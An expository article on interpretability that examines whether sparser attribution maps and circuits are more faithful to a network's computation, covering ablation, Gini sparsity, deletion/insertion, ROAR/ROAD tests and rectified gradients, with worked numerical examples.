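# Does Making an Explanation Sparser Make It More Faithful, or Only Easier to Read?

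## What it means for an explanation to be sparse, faithful or legible

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A large network has billions of adjustable weights, so nobody can read its computation directly. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, therefore often use sparse explanations, which keep only the few parts of the network or input that seem to matter and leave out the rest. Examples include a heat map that shows only its brightest pixels and a wiring diagram of two dozen components from a language model.

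Sparse explanations are easier to read more or less by construction. Whether they also describe the network better depends on what we require of a description and how we check it.

### Units, contributions and ablation

A unit is a single number inside the network, for instance the activation of one neuron, or of one channel at one position in an image network. Write $a_i$ for the activation of unit $i$ on a given input and $y$ for the output of interest, such as the score for the class "dog". The gradient $\partial y/\partial a_i$ is the rate at which $y$ changes when $a_i$ changes slightly and the later layers recompute. Backpropagation, a single backward pass through the network, yields the gradients of all units at once. Activation times gradient is the unit's contribution:

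$$c_i = a_i \,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}, \qquad y(a_i = 0) \approx y - c_i .$$

The second formula is a first-order Taylor approximation. If $y$ were linear in $a_i$, setting the unit to zero would lower the output by exactly $c_i$. The idea comes from compression. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) combined activation and gradient in this way to decide which parts of an image network to delete. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same derivation for finding small explanatory subnetworks.

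The estimate can fail badly because networks are not linear. If $y = \min(a, 1)$ and $a = 3$, the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is zero, yet setting $a$ to zero moves the output from 1 to 0. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, traced many missed components in language models to this kind of saturation. They also found that the estimate can miss a component that affects the output by two routes of opposite sign, because a small error in the estimate for one route can make the total look close to zero. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so a ranking by contribution may be fine for most units but badly wrong for a few.

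Ablation does without the approximation. The experimenter overwrites the activation, reruns the later layers and reads off the change. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a unit's usual level as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy for this reason, they suspected, and used the mean instead:

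$$a_i \leftarrow 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_i \leftarrow \bar{a}_i ,$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the unit's average over some reference set of inputs. Mean ablation removes what varies across that set and leaves what is constant. The choice of set is therefore part of the experiment, and not a small part. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A reference set that mixed prompts with different label words moved their results by up to one nat, a factor of about 2.7 in the odds. The intact model's whole preference for the right label was 0.55 nats with one kind of label and 1.14 with another.

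### Measuring sparsity

The simplest measure of sparsity is the fraction of units an explanation keeps, $k/N$ for $k$ units out of $N$. It suits explanations that either keep or drop each unit. It suits a map of graded scores less well, because a pixel with a score of 0.0001 counts as much as one with a score of 10, and ignoring tiny scores requires choosing a threshold.

The Gini index, borrowed from the study of income inequality, avoids the threshold. Take the absolute values of the scores and sort them so that $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(N)}$. Then

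$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{s_{(k)}}{\sum_j s_j}\left(\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}\right).$$

The Gini index $G$ is 0 when four pixels have equal scores and 0.75 when one of the four has the entire score. Its maximum approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six requirements, including that rescaling every score should change nothing and that adding zeros should increase sparsity. Only the Gini index met all six. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to attribution maps, which give every input pixel or token a score for how much it mattered. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding interacting features in image classifiers, uses the index to measure comprehensibility and scores faithfulness separately. This separation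 is sound because the index's formula contains nothing about the network, and the formula also discards the sign of every score.

### Legibility, output fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece from natural language processing, distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg credit earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter for the distinction, but later authors usually cite their version.

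Jacovi and Goldberg's best argument uses an imaginary heat map over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see the map will get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, even though it doesn't show how the model reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

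Sparse explanations need to be judged on three separate properties. Legibility is how easily a person can read the explanation, whether or not it is true of the network. Output fidelity is how closely the part of the network that the explanation keeps, run alone, reproduces the full network's output. Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the causal role of each kept component in the explanation matches its role in the full network.

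Output fidelity, which means matching a model's outputs, is easy to confuse with matching the steps that produce them, because the literature often uses "faithfulness" for both. Researchers who look for circuits, small sets of connected units said to carry out one task, commonly report a "faithfulness" score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define it as the degree to which the circuit replicates the full model's performance, which is output fidelity. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms, which can return the same sorted list by entirely different steps.

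### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Let $S$ be the selected set of units, $M$ the full set, and $F(S)$ the average output when the experimenter ablates everything outside $S$. The set is sufficient if $F(S) \approx F(M)$, so sufficiency is output fidelity under another name. It is necessary if the network fails without it, that is, if $F(M \setminus S)$ falls far below $F(M)$. To compare tasks, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, put both on a common scale:

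$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{F(S) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus S)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)} .$$

A score of 1 on the left means that the set alone recovers the full output, and a score of 1 on the right means that removing the set does as much damage as removing every candidate. The same pair of tests exists for inputs. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text models, tests whether the highlighted words are enough to make the prediction, and deletion and insertion scores apply the idea to pixels.

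The two tests can disagree when a network contains spare parts. Wang and colleagues describe a network that runs two identical subcircuits side by side and answers "yes" if either does. One subcircuit is sufficient, but removing it changes nothing, and an explanation that names it alone has missed half of the mechanism. They therefore added a stricter criterion. A set is complete if, for every subset $K$ of $S$,

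$$F(S \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K).$$

An explanation is complete if it and the network respond in the same way when both are damaged in the same way. The term's usage also varies. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit as complete when ablating it hurts performance as much as ablating every relevant component, which is closer to necessity.

Real language models can contain backup components. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all of these heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Their full circuit of 26 heads recovered 87% of the model's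 preference for the right name. A naive circuit without the backup heads matched the full model's output at least as closely but failed the completeness test far more easily. The fuller circuit did not fully pass the test either, since a targeted search found subsets of heads whose removal opened a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 87% of the original effect. Measuring heads by separate ablations can also reverse their order of importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the main name-copying heads and 0.74 for their backups. When they held downstream components fixed so that none could compensate, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

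### Three units that add up to one

Cancellation is harder to detect than duplication. Suppose three units add 5, −5 and 1 to give an output of 1. Because the output is their sum, these numbers are the units' exact contributions, and ablating a unit to zero removes its term.

| Units left in place | Output |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Third only | 1 |
| Second and third (first removed) | −4 |
| First and third (second removed) | 6 |
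| First and second (third removed) | 0 |

An explanation that keeps only the third of the three units reproduces the output exactly. It is also sparser, with the Gini index rising from 0.24 to 0.67. But removing the first unit from the full network lowers the output to −4. The explanation doesn't predict this drop, because it leaves out the first unit as if it had no effect.

The third unit in the example is sufficient, and it is necessary because the output falls to 0 without it. It also meets the definition of completeness, which only involves removing units from inside the selected set, while the problem lies outside that set. High output fidelity does not establish mechanism, and here adding necessity and completeness does not establish it either. Only an intervention on a discarded unit reveals the problem.

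A reader loses little from the short explanation leaving out the first two units if they cancel on every input the network will ever meet. But if they respond to different things and only happen to cancel on this input, the explanation can be wrong on others. On another image, the first might add 5 and the second nothing, so the output would be 6 where the explanation predicts 1. Testing one input can't show which is the case.

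Opposed effects of this sort occur in real models. In Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that push against whichever label the model saw last. Ablating them nearly tripled the model's margin in favour of the right answer. When they kept only their final selection of 189 heads, the margin rose above that of the intact model, by 0.89 nats with one kind of label and 1.26 with another. It rose because many of the discarded heads had been lowering it, so the selection leaves out part of what determines the intact model's answers.

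### Why sparsity might help, and why it might mislead

There are decent reasons to expect a sparser explanation to be a better one. A network has to handle every kind of input, but any one input may need only a few of its units. Units that help read road signs, for example, contribute little when the input is a picture of a dog. For tabular data, there is direct evidence that single decisions can be simple. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted how many of a person's features must be reset to typical values to reverse a prediction, and called this number the sparse explanation value. On German credit data with up to 20 features, the average was between 1.3 and 1.7 for four ordinary kinds of model, though it was about four on a home-loan dataset. The count doesn't measure how simple the steps inside the model are.

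A second reason is that one unit can serve several concepts. If a neuron responds to both fur and carpet, its full pattern of influence mixes the two, and an explanation of "dog" may be better without the carpet part. Olah makes a similar point about concepts spread over many neurons. Those neurons also represent other things, which account for part of the layer's response to small changes, and a good explanation need not copy that part.

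The third reason is noise. Backpropagation sums over every route from a pixel to the output, and many small irrelevant terms may accumulate across the layers into visible speckle. Chalasani and colleagues note that irrelevant features often receive sizeable scores, but they attribute this to artefacts in the training data or process. If the network really gives weight to irrelevant pixels, a cleaner map that leaves them out is less faithful. Chalasani and colleagues changed the network itself by training it on deliberately perturbed inputs, after which its maps became sparser.

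A sparse explanation can be unfaithful because of cancellation, duplication or dispersion, where an effect is the sum of many small ones. Gao and Gao ablated 288 heads of Llama-3.2-3B one at a time, and no single ablation moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats, so a cut-off slightly above that would have kept no heads. Yet ablating together the 24 heads ranked as working most strongly against the right answer raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

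Pressure towards sparsity can even make an explanation include a mechanism that the network lacks. Olah trained a transcoder, a sparse model that predicts a layer's output from its input, on a layer that takes the absolute value of each number it receives. The training penalised the transcoder for using many features at once. With ordinary data, it learned the right rule. When one particular input, with its first three numbers equal to 1, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that detected that input and produced the whole answer at once. Using one active feature instead of three is sparser and still gives the right output, but the original layer has no such detector. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model of logical operations, where common sparsity penalties can favour replacing a chain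 of several steps with a sum of single steps, which reproduces the behaviour but omits the intermediate steps.

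## Deletion and insertion tests, and what they can say about sparsity

Deletion and insertion tests are the usual way to check an attribution map against the network it explains. Both measure output fidelity, and both treat the map as a ranking of pixels. In the deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map scores highest, and records how the network's confidence in its original answer falls. In the insertion test, the experimenter starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. If the map gives its highest scores to the pixels the network depends on, confidence should fall fast under deletion and rise fast under insertion.

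### The procedure

The deletion and insertion scores in their present form come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), though earlier researchers had removed highly ranked pixels to see how a classifier degraded. RISE makes maps by covering an image with thousands of random masks, running the network on each masked copy and averaging the masks, weighted by the network's confidence on each copy. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a way to judge such maps without human opinion. A network may recognise cows by the grass around them, and a test that compares the map with a box drawn around the cow would penalise a map that correctly showed this.

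Their deletion score takes five steps:

1. Sort the pixels by their score in the map.
2. Run the network on the intact image and record its confidence in the class.
3. Set the next batch of pixels to zero, run the network again and record the new confidence.
4. Repeat until no pixels remain.
5. Plot confidence against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

For deletion, a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the experimenter starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels batch by batch, and a larger area is better. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion with the ResNet-50 network. Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

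Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred background for the insertion test and a plain one for the deletion test. Pixels pasted onto a plain background can form a misleading shape. For example, the classifier may classify an oval patch as a balloon. A blurred background leaves fewer sharp edges, and it raised the insertion scores of every method. They kept the plain background for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring would hardly remove anything.

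### Four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels that add 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to the output, so that the full image gives 1 and the blank image gives 0. A map that scores every pixel by its true contribution removes them in that order. The output goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0, and the trapezoid rule gives

$$A_{\text{del}} = \frac14\left(\frac{1}{2} + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 + \frac{0}{2}\right) = 0.3125 .$$

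No other order gives a smaller area. The insertion area is $1 - 0.3125 = 0.6875$, because inserting a pixel in an additive network raises the output by exactly as much as deleting it lowers the output.

Squaring every score makes the map sparser. The top pixel's share of the total rises from 50% to 68%, and the weak pixels almost disappear on a screen. The order of the pixels stays the same, so the deletion area stays at 0.3125. Any other transformation that preserves the order, such as cubing the scores or using a steeper colour scale, would also leave the area unchanged.

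A cut-off can change the score because it creates ties. If it keeps the top pixel and sets the other three to zero, the map no longer determines the order in which those three are removed. Removing them in the right order gives 0.3125 again, the reverse order gives 0.4375, and random tie-breaking gives 0.375 on average. The published algorithm has no rule for ties, so the score of a heavily thresholded map may depend on the sorting routine.

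| Map | Scores | Gini index | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| Squared | 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.0025 | 0.55 | 0.3125 |
| Top pixel only | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.3125 to 0.4375 |
| First two scores swapped | 0.3, 0.5, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.3625 |

The deletion and insertion scores depend on how a map ranks the pixels, not on how sparse it looks, so a method can improve its score only by changing their order. Thresholding also changes the order, and can improve the score by accident if the order it discards was worse than chance. Real tests are less sensitive to order because they remove pixels in batches. With batches of two, the first and last maps in the table both score 0.35 because the swapped pixels fall in the same batch.

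The deletion score also depends on how sparse the network's own evidence is. In an additive network with non-negative contributions, the smallest possible deletion area is $(1-G)/2$, where $G$ is the Gini index of the true contributions. Here that is $(1-0.375)/2 = 0.3125$. A low area can therefore mean that the network's evidence is concentrated in a few pixels, whatever the map looks like. This is a problem when comparing scores between networks, but not when comparing maps for one network on the same images. A pruned network may also get a better deletion score merely because it is fragile.

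Squaring can change the ranking of pixels when some scores are negative. A pixel with a score of −0.4 ranks last in a signed map, but its square, 0.16, can put it near the top. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, squared three common kinds of map and found that all three improved, from worse than a random ranking to slightly better. The improvement could come from the new ranking rather than from the squared maps' sparser look. Hooker and colleagues point out that squaring gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, and they suggest that a strongly negative pixel may matter as much as a strongly positive one.

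### Retraining on the damaged images

An image with large grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may fall because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures at random, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks from scratch on pictures with the same share of pixels missing, accuracy reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, but the original network could not use it.

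Hooker and colleagues address the problem with ROAR, short for remove and retrain. For each attribution method, the experimenter computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered data and measures its accuracy. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets at five removal levels, training five networks for each combination.

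The simplest maps did worse than a random ranking of pixels. With 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet images, accuracy was 63.5% for the random ranking, 66.8% for plain gradients, and 68.2% for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an image did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients, lowered accuracy to 11.1%, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients, lowered it to 10.4%. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, was no better than a single map and often worse, although people tend to prefer such maps because they look less noisy.

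Retraining makes the damaged images familiar, but it also replaces the network under study with a new one. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows how much hangs on this. They generated 16 features for each example, with feature $j$ given by

$$x_j = d_j\,\eta + 0.1\,(a_j z + \epsilon).$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The weight $a_j$ is non-zero for only four of the 16 features, $\eta$ is noise that affects all 16, and $\epsilon$ adds a little more noise. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so this ranking scored well on the deletion test. When they retrained the model after removing features, accuracy held until they began removing the informative ones.

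Hooker and colleagues count this in ROAR's favour, but it can be read another way. The noise $\eta$ contaminates the four informative features, so a least-squares model will generally give weight to the other 12 in order to subtract it. The original model then does depend on them, and the quick fall in accuracy correctly reflects that dependence. As in the cancellation problem, features that carry no information about the label can still contribute to the prediction. ROAR measures whether the remaining features hold enough information for a newly trained model, not what the original model computed. Similarly, if two regions of an image give the same evidence, the retrained model's accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network used only one.

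Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, keep and retrain (KAR), which preserves the top-ranked pixels and blanks out the rest. For judging sparse explanations it looks like the better fit, since it tests whether a small kept part is enough. The two experiments come close to reversing each other's verdict on ImageNet:

| Ranking | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (higher is better) | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (lower is better) |
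|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Gradients | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.3% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 53.4% | 10.4% |

Integrated gradients does better than the random ranking when the experimenter keeps the top pixels and worse when the experimenter removes them. VarGrad does the opposite. Hooker and colleagues put little weight on KAR, the test that keeps pixels, because it separates the methods weakly. With 30% of pixels kept, every method, including the random ranking, gave an accuracy between 67% and 73%. The reversal between keeping and removing probably has to do with where the pixels lie. Hooker and colleagues noticed that removing the pixels ranked highest by VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared took out whole objects, while the other methods' top pixels were scattered over the picture. A scattered tenth of an image gives a coarse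 copy of the whole scene when kept, but removing it loses little information because the neighbours of each missing pixel are still there.

### The shape of the hole

Retraining introduces another fault, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region as well as from the remaining pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, the experimenter blanks it out, and the retrained network learns to answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the test gives the good map a bad score.

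To show that this happens in practice, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone, with no image content at all. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the masks from one method were enough for an accuracy of almost 80%, against 85% for full images. They split the information that a damaged image $x'$ carries about the class $C$ into three terms, with $M$ for the mask:

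$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x') .$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The test is meant to measure $I(C;x'\mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixel values, while $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask's shape. The subtracted term could offset $I(C;M)$, but it drops to zero if the mask is visible in the damaged image. A constant filler colour makes the mask visible, and a small network could identify the filled pixels almost without error.

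Their remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together. It also adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot the averaging.

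The averaged filler made the rankings of explanation methods more consistent. An experimenter can remove the most relevant pixels first or the least relevant first, and a good map should do well both ways. With a constant filler, the rankings of eight methods under the two orders had a correlation of −0.01, essentially no agreement. One SmoothGrad variant was the worst of its group in one order and the best in the other. With the averaged filler, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a constant filler. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and it lets ROAD test the original network instead of a retrained one.

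A correlation of 0.61 still leaves a good deal of disagreement. Rong and colleagues remark that some of it may be legitimate, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being good at ordering the relevant ones. A more worrying problem is that smooth maps seem to have an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that the detailed map it proposes did slightly worse under ROAR than the broad patches of Grad-CAM, and that smoothing this map made its result similar to Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. The averaged filler may contribute to this bias, because an isolated missing pixel is easier to reconstruct from its neighbours than a large missing patch. A sparse map made of scattered points would then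 score lower because of its layout, even if it identified the right pixels.

### A high score by another internal route

ROAR and ROAD deal with what happens to the image, but neither checks what happens inside the network when confidence recovers. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, examined this by building maps solely to score well on insertion. For each of five levels, from 10% to 90% of the image replaced, they adjusted a soft mask by gradient steps to raise the score of the network's original class, with a penalty for keeping too many or too few pixels. Each smaller mask had to lie inside the next larger one, and they averaged the five to produce the map.

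They then looked for the internal channels that supported the network's answer on the intact image. Working in the last block before the classifier, they zeroed one channel at a time, always the one whose loss hurt confidence most, until confidence had halved. Finally they repeated the insertion test with that set of channels, $\mathcal S$, switched off throughout. The ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion area with } \mathcal S \text{ ablated}}{\text{insertion area of the intact network}}$$

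is the share of the score that does not need those channels. Their results for VGG16, an older image network, on 3,000 ImageNet pictures were as follows.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of insertion score surviving, $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 |
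| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 |
| Optimised, with activations held near their original values | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 |

The optimised map had by far the best insertion score, and it kept about 80% of that score when the channels behind the original answer were removed. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.849 and kept 82%. Removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method, so the number of channels removed does not explain the drop for ordinary maps. Zhang and McMillan call the optimised map's result pathway rerouting, in which the partly restored image produces the right class through features that had little to do with the original decision.

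A second experiment supports them. They ran the procedure on an all-black image, targeting each of the other 999 classes in turn. Using only black and a uniform filler, it made four convolutional networks output the target class in 93% to 98% of cases. The patterns it found can't have been evidence from a photograph.

The optimised maps were also hard to read. In a sample of 100 images, the largest connected piece held about 2% of the selected pixels, compared with 76% when Zhang and McMillan blocked optimisation steps that would move activations away from their original values. The maps with the highest output fidelity in the comparison were therefore hard to read and, by their measure, low in mechanistic faithfulness. Blocking those steps lost much of the score and returned the surviving share to the level of ordinary methods.

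This doesn't discredit every good insertion score. Zhang and McMillan deliberately attacked the test, and the ordinary methods show no sign of the same trick. The measure $\rho$ is also rough. It has no threshold above which a map counts as unfaithful, and it depends on zeroing channels, since replacing them with their averages sometimes gave ratios above one. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, a similar measure gave 0.45 for the optimised maps and 0.46 and 0.47 for two ordinary methods, so it didn't distinguish them. Zhang and McMillan also leave open whether ROAD's filler would make rerouting harder.

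In their table, integrated gradients have the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. In the additive example the two areas always sum to one, so both scores rank the maps in the same order. In a real network the two rankings can be completely different, so a paper that reports only one score gives an incomplete comparison.

### Does a dense map do worse?

Some researchers explain a map's score by its density or breadth. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, developed Grad-ELLM, a method for mapping which words matter to a language model's answer. They tested it on three classification tasks, removing or adding 5% of the tokens at a time. They measured how often the model's answer flipped, so a lower insertion score is better. On Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-ELLM's insertion score was 0.175, against 0.142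 for the best method. They attribute the worse score to the map's density, because a little noise can change the order of words when many have similar scores.

The paper's results allow a partial check because they include a sparser version of the method. The standard version softens the model's attention weights, which spreads the scores over more words, while the sparser one uses the original weights. On Llama, the sparser version improved insertion from 0.175 to 0.158. On Mistral-7B, it was marginally worse, at 0.176 compared with 0.174 for the standard version. The explanation is therefore plausible for Llama but unsupported for Mistral-7B. The improvement on Llama must have come from a change in how the words were ranked. Using the original weights can change the ranking because Grad-ELLM multiplies the attention weights by another quantity and adds up the results over several layers.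 Squaring the finished map would also have made it sparser, but without changing the ranking or the insertion score.

Density has a direct effect in a different family of tests. The "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness (the text-model counterpart of deletion) keep or drop each word at random, with a probability equal to its score. A map with high scores throughout therefore keeps more words. On film reviews, Huang and Chan found that random scores kept 80 words on average and sparse gradient maps about 20. The random scores duly got 0.132 for sufficiency, well ahead of the 0.087 or so for the gradient maps. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all the scores in a map to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

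$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

This control uses the squaring from the four-pixel example, which changes how sparse a map is without changing the order of its scores. When all nine methods kept the same share of words, random scores had the lowest sufficiency on Llama, averaged over a range of shares. Their earlier lead had come from the number of words they kept.

The breadth of a map seemed to matter in a study of segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of map on two datasets. They took the top 20% of pixels inside the target object and either replaced them with the average colour or inserted them into a blank picture. Maps made by masking one square of the image at a time and measuring the effect did best on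 deletion but worst on insertion, where their gains were 0.097 and 0.031 on the two datasets. The broad maps from a relative of Grad-CAM did best on insertion, with gains of 0.281 and 0.123.

Sakib and colleagues conclude that insertion favours broader maps, and they decline to rank methods by it. But every method inserted the same number of pixels on a given object, so any advantage of a broad map must come from which pixels it selected, perhaps because adjoining pixels form a patch that the network can recognise. The differences are also uncertain. The gain of 0.281 has a standard deviation of 0.196 between runs, and the study tested only one cut-off, whereas the usual scores cover a whole curve.

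### Changing the filler changes the verdict

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast MRI, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the remaining settings matter. They trained a transformer to classify scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and ran the deletion test on 116 scans in steps of 5%, removing patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, made the transformer skip the patch, so it needed no filler.

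With black patches, a random ranking had a deletion area of 0.355 and six class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so by that test none of the maps was much better than random. When the same maps were tested with attention masking, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the black patches, which were darker than anything in the scans, disrupted the network so badly that their position hardly mattered.

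They also report that the best method changes with the settings. A method that combines attention with gradients came first with black patches, Grad-CAM came first with white ones, and the two tied under attention masking. When only the first 30% of the removal steps counted, the attention-based method led again, 0.110 to 0.117. These gaps are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence that the best method changes is weak. The difference between 0.355 and 0.512 for the random ranking is much better supported. The network was right on only 57% of the scans, and the study covers one architecture and one task.

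Insertion scores also depend on the filler. When Zhang and McMillan produced and tested their constrained maps with a blurred background instead of a blank one, the average score on the same 500 images rose from 0.487 to 0.628. That difference is larger than the gaps between most methods in their main comparison, so scores from papers with different fillers are not comparable. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes ranking methods across many settings. Pooling should reduce the influence of any one filler or step size, but it can't remove a bias that all the settings share, such as a bias toward smooth maps. A stricter check needs images where the right answer is known, for example because the experimenter planted a patch that the network has to use.

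## Rectified gradients: keeping only the high-scoring units during backpropagation

Applying a cut-off to a finished attribution map does little more than create ties between pixels. Discarding units earlier, during the backward pass that produces the map, can change how the pixels are ranked. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed the most direct version of this idea. Their method, rectified gradient or RectGrad, passes the gradient back only through the units with the highest contributions in each layer.

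Plain gradient maps are covered in speckle. Kim and colleagues argue that this happens because networks don't filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. Background features pass through the layers along with the object's features, so the gradient is non-zero in the background too. RectGrad filters out irrelevant features during backpropagation.

### The rule

The rule applies at each ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Write $a_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of unit $i$ in layer $l$ and $R_i^{(l+1)}$ for the gradient that reaches it from the layers above. Ordinary backpropagation passes this gradient on if the unit is active and blocks it otherwise. RectGrad sets a stricter condition:

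$$R_i^{(l)} = \mathbb{1}\!\left[a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau\right] R_i^{(l+1)} .$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\tau$ is the $q$-th percentile of the products in that layer, so $q = 98$ lets through at most 2% of the layer's units. At the input, RectGrad multiplies the surviving gradient by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

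With its threshold $\tau$ set to zero, RectGrad is guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative results removed at the end. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, passes a gradient only if the unit is active and the gradient is positive. A ReLU activation is never negative, so the product $a_i R_i$ is positive in just those cases, and RectGrad passes the same gradients.

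This equivalence holds over much of the range of $q$. On ImageNet pictures of a butterfly, the maps barely changed between $q = 20$ and $q = 80$. Kim and colleagues suggest that most units in a ReLU network are inactive, so most products are zero and the percentile stays near zero. The maps became sparser only above about $q = 80$. Between 80 and 90 they showed the butterfly with some flowers and grass, and above 95 they showed mainly the spots on its wings.

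### Four ways to choose a unit

Kim and colleagues defend the product of activation and gradient with a small linear example:

$$f = a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4 + b, \qquad (a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4) = (3,2,1,0).$$

The four units have gradients of 1, 10, −100 and 1000, and contributions of 3, 20, −100 and 0. With $q = 74$, only one unit gets through, and each of four plausible rules selects a different one.

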